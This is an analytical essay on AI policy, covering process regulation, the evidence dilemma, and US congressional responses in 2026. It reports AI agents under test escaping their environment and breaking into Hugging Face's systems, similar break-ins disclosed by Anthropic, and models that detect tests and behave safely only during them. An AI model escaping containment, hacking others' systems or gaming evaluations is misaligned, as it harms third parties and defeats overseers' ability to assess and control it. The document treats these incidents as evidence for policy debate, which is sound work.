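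Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which reduces that uncertainty.

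They propose 15 goals for process rules. Developers would register their most advanced systems with the government, report their own risk assessments, pay for independent ones, and report serious incidents promptly. They would also have to document whether they had a procedure for shutting a system down. The government would receive the full documents, and the public would receive a redacted version.

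Another goal would be to let courts compare a company's documents with its competitors'. If a model caused an accident that every other developer had tested for, a judge could see that this company had not run the test. At present, companies have a reason to avoid writing risks down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help someone sue the company. A duty to document risks would remove much of the advantage of staying silent.

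In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions against the 15 goals. The table adds up their ratings.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Proposed, at least in part | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Britain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

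The ratings cover written rules but not their enforcement, and they give every goal equal weight. Britain's only point is for the AI Security Institute, which produced the evidence behind the government's response to Mythos without any law requiring developers to cooperate. The American row covers only federal policy and predates the state laws.

Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that the goals would burden companies by saying that large developers have already promised to do much of this work voluntarily. That is less reassuring for smaller developers, who have made no such promises. Casper and colleagues also address the fear that process rules would lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

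They pay less attention to who would read the documents. In the earlier calculation, a reporting rule was worth adopting at a 5 per cent chance of danger because it prevented a twentieth of the harm. If nobody reads the reports, the rule prevents no harm and isn't worth adopting, however likely the danger is.

### Does the comparison with tobacco hold?

To support their argument, Casper and colleagues print Lofgren's letter about SB 1047 beside two older statements and invite readers to guess which is which. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The three texts are very similar, but that does not show that Lofgren was wrong, because people also ask for more evidence when it really is missing.

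Evidence that smoking was harmful existed years before the first federal rule on cigarettes. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society that found a 52 per cent higher death rate among smokers. The cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm while they paid for public statements about uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous".

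Climate change is a closer comparison to AI because the warnings came before most of the damage. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Researchers at ExxonMobil later forecast warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. But the researchers were extending a measured trend in a physical system they understood fairly well, and nobody has an equally good model of how people might lose control of AI.

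AI companies have also behaved differently from tobacco and oil companies so far. Many have published safety frameworks and called for transparency, and some of their own staff warn of catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume that AI companies have the same motives as those industries. The warnings about tobacco and climate change also proved right. A fair test would need a list of warnings from the same decades that proved wrong, and neither paper provides one.

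The analogy is strongest on who has the information. In all three industries, companies knew more about the dangers of their products than the government did. On a 2024 transparency index, major AI developers scored an average of 31 per cent for what they disclosed about reducing risks and 15 per cent for what they disclosed about their models' effects on society. History is therefore a much stronger argument for making companies share what they know than for restricting what they build, because there may be no hidden proof of the most extreme risks.

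The dispute hardly matters for some harms, because the evidence for them already meets a high standard. The first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, treated scams, sexual images made without consent, and biased decisions as established harms. It described the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as incomplete but growing. The hacking incidents during tests in 2026 have strengthened part of that evidence.

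### The middle ground and a law in California

Some researchers have tried to combine the two positions. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 others argued that a government should have strong evidence of a risk before it adopts a "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues found the group's proposed next steps too vague to use and complained that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to AI companies.

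In July 2025 the same 17 people, with three new co-authors, published more specific proposals and a statement of their outside interests. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices and monitor harms afterwards. They also proposed legal protection for independent researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith, since companies' terms of service often forbid this. By then they agreed with Casper and colleagues on most of the immediate measures. They still put more emphasis on marginal risk, and suggested strengthening defences outside AI, such as checks on who buys the materials for a biological weapon.

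The three new co-authors had all worked on the California report, which Newsom requested in September 2024 and received the following June. The report does not endorse any bill. It contributes to the dispute mainly by broadening what counts as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues include simulations, adversarial tests and lessons from history, and note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. Accepting these kinds of evidence makes a high standard easier to meet without lowering it. However, physicists understand nuclear explosions well enough to predict them, while a simulation of AI's effects is reliable only if its assumptions are sound.

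Governments also compare the costs of acting on climate change with the costs of not acting. A British government review estimated that unchecked warming could cost 5 to 20 per cent of global output a year, while reducing emissions would cost about 1 per cent. If reducing emissions prevented the whole loss, it would be worthwhile if the chance of a 5 per cent loss was above 20 per cent, or the chance of a 20 per cent loss was above 5 per cent. There are no comparable estimates for AI.

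Three months after receiving the report, Newsom signed SB 53, the law on safety plans and incident reports. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of safety rules and examples, reproduces the legislature's reasons, which are close to those of Casper and colleagues. The legislature found that major developers already published such plans voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. It treated this shortage of evidence as a reason to act, and concluded that reporting had to become mandatory and standardised.

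The report had recommended trusting developers' expertise while having outsiders verify their claims. SB 53 required much of the reporting it recommended and protected whistleblowers, but did not require independent audits. The report probably made SB 53 easier for Newsom to sign, since he had asked for the report himself. But SB 1047 would also have required transparency about safety, and leading companies could easily accept a duty they already fulfilled. SB 53 might have passed in a similar form without the report.

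### Could researchers agree on the evidence?

Legislators would find it easier to apply any standard of evidence if scientists agreed on what the evidence showed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, organise that agreement. The conference attracted more than 16,000 people in 2024. It publishes AI research but has no procedure for finding out what its members agree on.

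Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its authors try to agree through repeated discussion rather than by voting. They use standard terms for numerical ranges of likelihood and record disagreements they cannot resolve. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. He suggests that NeurIPS start with a permanent working group, a special category of papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

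The researchers might begin with technical questions that laws already depend on. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to use "state of the art" evaluations, but experts disagree about which evaluations qualify. They also disagree about whether the computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide which developers a law should cover. Progress on either question would help officials even if researchers still disagreed about the risk of extinction.

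Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is not NeurIPS's job, and others that the field is too divided. He replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure it. A harder problem is that the conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry. He thinks its existing conflict-of-interest procedures can handle this, but they were designed for reviewing papers, not for advising on laws that affect the sponsors.

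Consensus can also distort what officials hear. Bommasani acknowledges criticism that the climate panel focused on expected outcomes, which its members could agree on, and gave less attention to extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus statement might leave out the possibilities that would matter most in an expected-cost calculation. If legislators refused to act until researchers agreed, a minority could block a rule by continuing to disagree.

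### Do reporting duties solve the evidence dilemma?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful measures, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Reporting duties ease the dilemma by getting evidence to officials sooner. Anthropic chose to disclose the three break-ins in its test runs. If every large developer had to report such cases in the same form, officials could compare companies and notice a rising trend before a disaster. The European Union and California already require developers to share some information about risks. Illinois and New York were considering bills with yearly outside audits when the California report appeared. New York's eventual law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it has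 not yet been tested.

These duties are less useful against dangers that develop inside models before anyone is hurt. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling tests from real use, and that test performance does not reliably predict the risk in later use. A company could publish every result honestly and still give officials false reassurance. Incident reports avoid this problem because they describe real events, but the first report of an irreversible harm would come too late.

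More reports also don't settle when a government should act. Some developers have dealt with this by making "if-then commitments", deciding in advance what they will do if a model reaches a certain capability level. A company might promise, for example, to tighten security if a model could help novices make weapons. The 20 researchers who published their proposals in July 2025 favour this approach for governments because people who disagree about when a danger will appear may still agree on how to respond to it.

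A legislature could require an independent audit whenever a developer cannot rule out that its model would help novices make a biological weapon. This rule would put the burden of proof on developers before anyone knew whose model would trigger it first. Legislators would still have to decide which tests could rule out the danger, and a model that detected those tests might behave safely only during them.

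## The United States Congress in 2026

Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as audits and incident reports. By September 2026, members of Congress had proposed several such rules, and dozens of members were calling for urgent action on AI. By early December, Congress had enacted none of the proposals.

### Worries in April, bills in July

On 16 April a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes members who agreed that AI was a problem but disagreed about what the problem was. One Democrat worried that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data. A Republican asked about pornographic images made from a person's likeness, and another feared that a model might stop American forces from killing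 an enemy because it considered this immoral. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but said the government should seriously fund AI safety research. Many members also brought up Mythos, which Anthropic had recently announced.

Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on 29 April solely on the danger AI poses to human survival. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), his four guests included Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two Chinese experts who joined online. All four thought that prominent warnings were not overstated, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity.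 Sanders complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. In May, 35 members of Congress signed a letter about AI.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts code and AI models for other developers. Two days after OpenAI disclosed this, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most expensive systems to keep the ability to shut them down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of $20 million a day.

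Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the Frontier Act, which appeared on the same day, 23 July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the bill would require audits of large developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk".

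The breach did not produce the Frontier Act, which grew out of a draft from June. The Kill Switch Act was probably well advanced already, because two days is very little time to write a bill and find a partner in the other party. Its wording also suggests an earlier origin. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might not have applied to the breach, which began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Sponsors responding to the breach would probably have made sure that their bill covered it.

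### Technical reports in August, a resignation in September

On 26 August OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published technical reports on the breach. Thirteen days later Jacob Coxon used the post about AI developers' fear of human extinction to announce that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

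| | Reports of 26 August | Post of 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Source | OpenAI and two research groups | One departing researcher |
| Subject | A breach that had happened | A catastrophe that might happen |
| Was Congress sitting? | No | No |
| Days until the midterm elections | 69 | 56 |
| What members did in the following days | Two announced plans for a ban on superintelligence, and two discussed a select committee with their party's leader | Dozens called for urgent action |

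Three days after the post, Solender reported that most of the members calling for action were Democrats and a handful were Republicans. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* lists some of the proposals made on 9 September. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for urgent talks with China about safety tests.

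The contrast with August is large but probably smaller than it looks, because journalists sought lawmakers' reactions to the post and there is no similar survey of reactions to the technical reports. A researcher could correct for this by counting every member's statements each week, much as Schiff counted Twitter messages.

Some of the September activity was also a late response to the breach. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a Senate subcommittee was investigating the breach, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman asking for information about it. That day Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act and cited the breach as an example of the danger. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking and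 controlling AI agents. They announced the bill one day after Coxon's post, so they had probably been working on it already.

Two other proposals came before the resignation. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on 3 September that they would introduce a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which their summary defined partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities. Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had met Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, the week before the post to discuss a select committee on AI. The post then drew more attention to both ideas.

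### OpenAI's appeal and three days in the Capitol

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements that would apply only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable models. The requirements would include common tests, independent assessments and rules for reporting incidents. The company's head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that "Congress should act before it adjourns". OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and said that the recent jump in capabilities had made it reconsider.

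Companies that welcome regulation in general can still oppose particular rules. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and others have at times privately warned against measures they considered too burdensome. But a developer had publicly told Congress not to wait for a perfect bill, which made it harder to blame the delay on industry opposition alone.

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was writing a bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said it was the only proposal with a chance of passing before 2027 and might appear the following week. The bill would require developers to work with government experts to test models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. AI companies and advocacy groups were already sending Senate staff comments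 on the draft.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Congress returned two days later, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on AI testing, chips and cyberattacks.

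By 15 September the Klobuchar bill still had no public text. Thune told reporters he would see whether it got "any traction", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). After their weekly policy lunch that day, several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

The next day Sanders held a private, bipartisan briefing for senators. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), published beforehand, listed three speakers for the hour: Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. No AI company had a speaker on the list. Afterwards, Tegmark said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He was one of the speakers and had campaigned for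 years to raise that concern, so his impression is weak evidence of what senators took from the briefing.

Also on 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to speed a bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can stop by objecting. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a "kill switch" in advanced models but leave companies in charge of using it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Kennedy had said that morning that a broader AI law "would be impossible" before the elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the window for action before then, which OpenAI had called open a week earlier, had "essentially shut".

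### The case against acting

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued against legislating mainly because he thought warnings about the end of humanity were overstated and feared that a moratorium would end the United States' lead over China. He said that he supported guardrails but that AI companies could police themselves and slow down if they wanted to. WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) quotes an interview in which he also warned against an "emergency session" to regulate AI. He preferred to start by bringing AI executives to Washington.

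His objection to haste is reasonable. A law written in four days by people who disagree about the problem could easily be bad, and the Kill Switch Act's wording shows that even sponsors who know the subject can leave out the kind of incident people worry about most. But his argument about China mainly answers Sanders and Casar, who wanted to pause advanced development. Most of the other bills proposed tests, audits, reports or a way to turn a system off. These would take companies time and money, but far less than a moratorium would.

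President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He posted about AI seven times on 14 September, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*. He argued that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that AI and data centres would be an unequalled source of economic growth. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

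His question is fair, but it has more than one possible answer. The executives may sincerely be afraid, or they may expect rules to hurt their competitors more. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican who disagreed with Trump about the need for safeguards, suspected that executives might want a monopoly. OpenAI's proposal to exempt start-ups partly answers that suspicion, though a company can also gain from helping to write the rules. Trump is right that existing law gives the government power over companies whose systems break into computers. It is less clear whether this power lets officials inspect a model before it does harm. In August his administration had introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release.

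Trump had previously said he favoured kill switches, so he might have been more likely to sign a bill limited to those than a broad one.

Paul objected to the scope of Kennedy's bill. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Lieu and Moran's bill largely avoids this problem by covering only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. To be covered, a system that a company offers to others must also have earned at least $500 million the year before. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee study superintelligence first, and Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

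### Bills, votes and laws

In mid-September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens of bills to regulate or promote the AI industry. The table covers nine proposals on AI safety, drawn mainly from the bill lists in WLRN and Broadband Breakfast.

| Proposal | First public date | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | By May 2025 | In committee, with no markup |
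| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for federal testing | Before the resignation | Sponsors asked for a vote on 15 September |
| American Leadership in AI Act, a package of more than 20 earlier proposals | 27 April 2026 | No markup |
| Frontier Act | 23 July | Trahan was rewriting it in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | In committee on 26 November |
| Ban on superintelligence | 3 September | Sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September |
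| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September | Announced |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill | A version from 2023, under revision | No new text by mid-September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | By 16 September | Paul blocked it |

A markup is the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and decides whether to send it on. At least six of the nine proposals were public before Coxon's post. There is no report that either chamber voted on any of them in 2026, or that any became law. Kennedy's bill came closest, but the Senate did not vote on it because one objection was enough to stop it.

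House leaders scheduled a vote in September on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. The bill addresses one of voters' complaints about AI but not the behaviour of AI systems. Anyone counting "AI bills" that reached the floor would have to separate the two subjects.

Congress also responded to the warnings in ways that did not require a law. Senators opened an investigation, wrote to companies and attended a briefing. On 19 November, a group of House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group with no power to approve bills. Seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). The caucus plans to promote bipartisan bills and, after an AI incident, to quickly gather developers, independent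 experts and officials to brief lawmakers. These briefings could help future evidence reach members who do not sit on a technology committee. Obernolte and Lieu led an earlier House task force on AI, which had 24 members. The package of bills they introduced in April had still not had a markup by late November.

### Calendar, committees and party control

When the House returned on 14 September, it had four working days before a six-week recess for the election campaign. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. The lame duck session, the last weeks of the old Congress, followed the elections on 3 November. Lieu wanted to pass his bill then because unpassed bills expire when a new Congress begins in January, and sponsors have to reintroduce them.

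Lack of time was less of an obstacle when leaders agreed on the aim and had a bill that Congress expected to pass. The annual defence bill was due in the same weeks, and after a scandal over the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and suspected Chinese espionage, members of both parties tried to use it to add new limits on chip sales to China, with support from both Johnson and Jeffries. Framing AI as a competition also helped the push for chip limits, while opponents of safety rules used the same framing to argue against those rules.

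AI laws are harder to pass because AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, and no congressional committee is responsible for the whole subject. The Kill Switch Act went to the Homeland Security Committee and the whistleblower bill to the Education and Workforce Committee. The other bills would also give the work to different departments. Trahan and Obernolte chose the Commerce Department, while Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to run the tests.

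A select committee could bring this work together, but only if existing committees gave up some of their power. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea for that reason. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled it out as of October. In the Senate, Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Schumer, who had not stated a position. Hindustan Times reports that earlier working groups and new committees on AI produced little more than basic proposals and road maps, so a new panel would not guarantee a law.

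Party control mattered most in September. The majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and in the House, Speaker Mike Johnson made that decision. The Senate needs 60 votes to pass most legislation, and the president can veto bills that pass both chambers.

Democrats then won both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January they can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and schedule votes without Republican permission. They will still need at least four Republican senators to pass most bills. Overriding a Trump veto will require two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every member votes.

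These numbers make it risky for Democrats to write a stricter bill. Much of the dispute is about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the original Frontier Act because it would block some new state rules. In November Trahan proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws and add audits for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Without his support, the bill might please more Democrats but still lose the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

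As of 4 December, Congress had no clear consensus on the main content of a law, on preemption, or on a new Senate committee, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump still opposed anything that might hold back the industry. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and several states had passed their own laws.

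### Why did Congress react in September?

Earlier warnings may have added up until a small push was enough, as in the threshold model. Lawmakers' own documents give this some support. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports a letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. The founders of the safety caucus cited the July breach and Anthropic's disclosure of similar incidents. Tegmark's two appearances provide a rough comparison, since he warned about AI on Sanders's panel in April, before the breach, and returned in September, after it, to brief senators of both parties.

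Coxon's post had too, so the comparison cannot settle the matter. Statements from September cannot settle it either. The breach was the best documented example available, so a senator might mention it in a letter whether he had worried about it since July or ignored it until Coxon resigned. Dated drafts and staff emails could show which was true. If Hawley's staff had begun preparing their investigation in August, for example, the technical reports would deserve more of the credit.

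Members of Congress may have responded because Coxon was a credible insider, and his lost equity and his former colleagues' support made him more credible. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the newspaper's reporters that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before and that the post was "obviously a wake-up call". This account explains the speed of the response well. Amodei's essay cannot explain the first reactions, because dozens of members had reacted before he published it.

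But OpenAI is an insider too, and it had published its own account of the breach on 26 August, even though admitting that its agents had broken into another company was not in its interest. Some politicians also distrusted Coxon. The committee leader thought he was wrong, and Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser, shared posts about whether he had coordinated with non-profit groups that donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, described calls to hand regulation to governments as "naked political activism". Cruz still called the subject "scary stuff" and kept working on the Klobuchar bill, so his interest does not seem to have depended on trusting Coxon.

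The message was also much simpler than a technical report, and a legislator could repeat it in one sentence without knowing how AI agents work. But simplicity alone is a weak explanation. The breach had provided a simple story since July, in which AI agents escaped from a test and hacked a company, and Hinton had been giving an equally simple warning about extinction. The email experiment by Schiff and Schiff adds little support for this explanation, because clicking on a link takes much less commitment than calling for a special session.

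It is unclear from the record how much lawmakers were responding to the story of the breach and how much to Coxon, because the story came in Coxon's own post. Separating the two effects would require the same sentence from an outsider at about the same time, or a technical report from someone who had resigned to publish it. Most plausibly, the breach gave lawmakers a concrete danger to point to, and Coxon gave them a reason to talk about it that week.

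The elections explain the form of the response better than its timing. They were ten weeks away when the technical reports came out and eight weeks away when Coxon resigned, and a two-week difference is too small to account for the change. In a September poll that AP cites, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Calling for action carries little risk for a candidate, and many Democrats promised to deal with AI in 2027 if they won. House Republican leaders chose to hold a vote on electricity costs, which voters already complained about.

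Some behaviour fits this explanation less well. Luna and Roy broke with their party's leaders on AI, and Roy said that Republican friends had "scolded" him for raising the subject. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was not seeking re-election, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, although he wanted the industry to lead on rules. The safety caucus started 16 days after the elections, but its members may have been thinking about the next campaign, particularly since an NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily with more than half of voters.

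Members of Congress may post statements about AI because they fear the technology or because they fear losing an election. Comparing safe and marginal seats would help to distinguish these motives. If members in close races were much more likely to speak out after 8 September than colleagues from the same party in safe seats, the electoral explanation would be more plausible. Repeating the comparison with cosponsorships in 2027 would be more informative, because the next election will be further away and a bill might actually pass.

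## How attention to AI differs from attention to other policy problems

Congress was unusually active on AI in September 2026, but AI had taken up legislators' time for years, mostly for reasons other than safety. People who follow AI policy often claim that AI differs from other policy problems in five ways. They say that its most serious harms are forecasts, that evidence about it goes out of date within months, and that AI companies warn the public about their own products. They also say that no single committee or official statistic covers AI, and that the parties have not settled their positions on it. Comparing AI with older problems such as climate change, nuclear power and pandemics can help test each claim.

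### How much legislatures talk about AI

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) counts AI bills in the two Congresses from 2021 to 2024, and Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* gives a figure for the next Congress. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) counts state AI bills aimed at private companies.

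Two sources cover other countries. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts mentions of AI in the proceedings of 75 national legislatures. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) uses about 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 | 102 in 2025 |
| AI bills introduced in Congress | 75 in 2021–22, 150 in 2023–24 | 145 from January 2025 to about February 2026 |
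| State bills on private companies' use of AI | 86 in 2023 | 589 in 2025, and at least 240 by 1 February 2026 |
| State AI laws passed | Fewer than 10 in 2020 | 150 in 2025 |
| Mentions of AI in 75 legislatures | 1,557 in 2023 | 1,889 in 2024 |
| AI's share of speech in 33 parliaments | 1.06% in 2023 | 1.70% in January to April 2026 |

The number of AI witnesses in Congress jumped after the release of ChatGPT and was lower in 2025 than in 2023, while most other measures kept rising. Six of the 75 AI bills in Congress from 2021–22 became law. None of the 150 from 2023–24 did, although the annual defence bill included some AI provisions. Legis1 reports that one of the next 145 became law.

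These totals depend heavily on what people count as AI. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker of state bills, includes self-driving cars, facial recognition and budget items that attract AI investment. Stanford HAI counts a state law only if its text contains the words "artificial intelligence". All the counts end before September 2026.

AI's share of parliamentary speech is still small. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) sorts speeches in 28 European parliaments into 21 ordinary policy topics, such as the economy and the running of government. An equal split would give each topic 4.8 per cent. AI's share, measured in a separate study, is 1.70 per cent, a little over a third of that. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different parliaments, and a speech about AI and jobs could count towards both subjects.

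### Jobs, data centres, children and China

None of these totals measures attention to AI safety. The parliamentary study comes closest, because it separates out debate about work. Work made up 18.0 per cent of speech about AI in 2023 and 33.8 per cent in early 2026. Multiplying these figures by AI's share of all speech gives:

- AI and work: from 0.19 to 0.57 per cent of all speech
- the rest of the AI debate: from 0.87 to 1.13 per cent

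About three-fifths of the growth in attention to AI was therefore growth in attention to jobs. Safety was one of many subjects that made up the rest.

Stanford HAI sorts congressional witnesses into 12 subjects, none of which is safety. Between 2017 and 2025, 49 witnesses appeared at House hearings on AI and national security, 36 on finance and the economy, 20 on users' risks and rights, and 15 on education and the workforce. A witness on loss of control might fall under general AI governance, which had 60 witnesses. Searching for the word "safety" instead would understate Republicans' interest, since Carvão and colleagues found that they had come to prefer "guardrails".

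MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, written by lawyers, predicted that Congress would concentrate on chip exports to China, data centres, child safety and fake images, and the workforce. Each of these attracts attention more easily than AI safety. Voters see their electricity bills every month, the government publishes employment figures, and parents can testify about what a chatbot said to their child. Competition with China already had committees, export rules and supporters in both parties.

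Suppose a committee chair has room for one hearing in March. She can invite the parents, a power company with figures on household bills, or a researcher who tested a model that the developer has since replaced. The first two will be easier to explain to her colleagues and constituents, even if she thinks the third is the most important. Congress's record suggests a similar preference for problems that are easy to explain. One AI law it has passed, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a report.

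AI also competes with other issues for lawmakers' attention. On 25 February 2026, Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI and robotics had begun the most profound technological revolution in history. The senator before him spoke about immigration enforcement in Minneapolis (Congressional Record, 2026).

But attention to one AI issue may help another. A member of Congress who has learned how models work because of deepfakes needs less explanation when a researcher brings her a test result. Bill Foster said in September 2026 that AI was consistently one of the top issues, perhaps the top one, for voters in his Illinois district. Nobody has measured whether members who start with jobs or data centres later take an interest in safety.

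### Harms that nobody has counted

A congressional staffer told Carvão and colleagues that Congress is most comfortable reacting to "a rupture or big problem" and finds it harder to act on projections. The staffer was explaining why AI bills had stalled, but the same difficulty would apply to any future danger.

Nuclear power is a good comparison. In the early 1970s no American power plant had ever released a large amount of radiation, so regulators could not calculate how often this happened. Engineers estimated it by dividing the accident into steps whose failure rates they could count. With invented numbers, a pump might fail once in 100 years, its backup might fail one time in 100, and the crew might miss the problem one time in ten:

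1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 accident in 100,000 years

This method works only if the failures are independent. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, and a misleading indicator light led operators to make the problem worse. Still, the method gave regulators something to check and correct.

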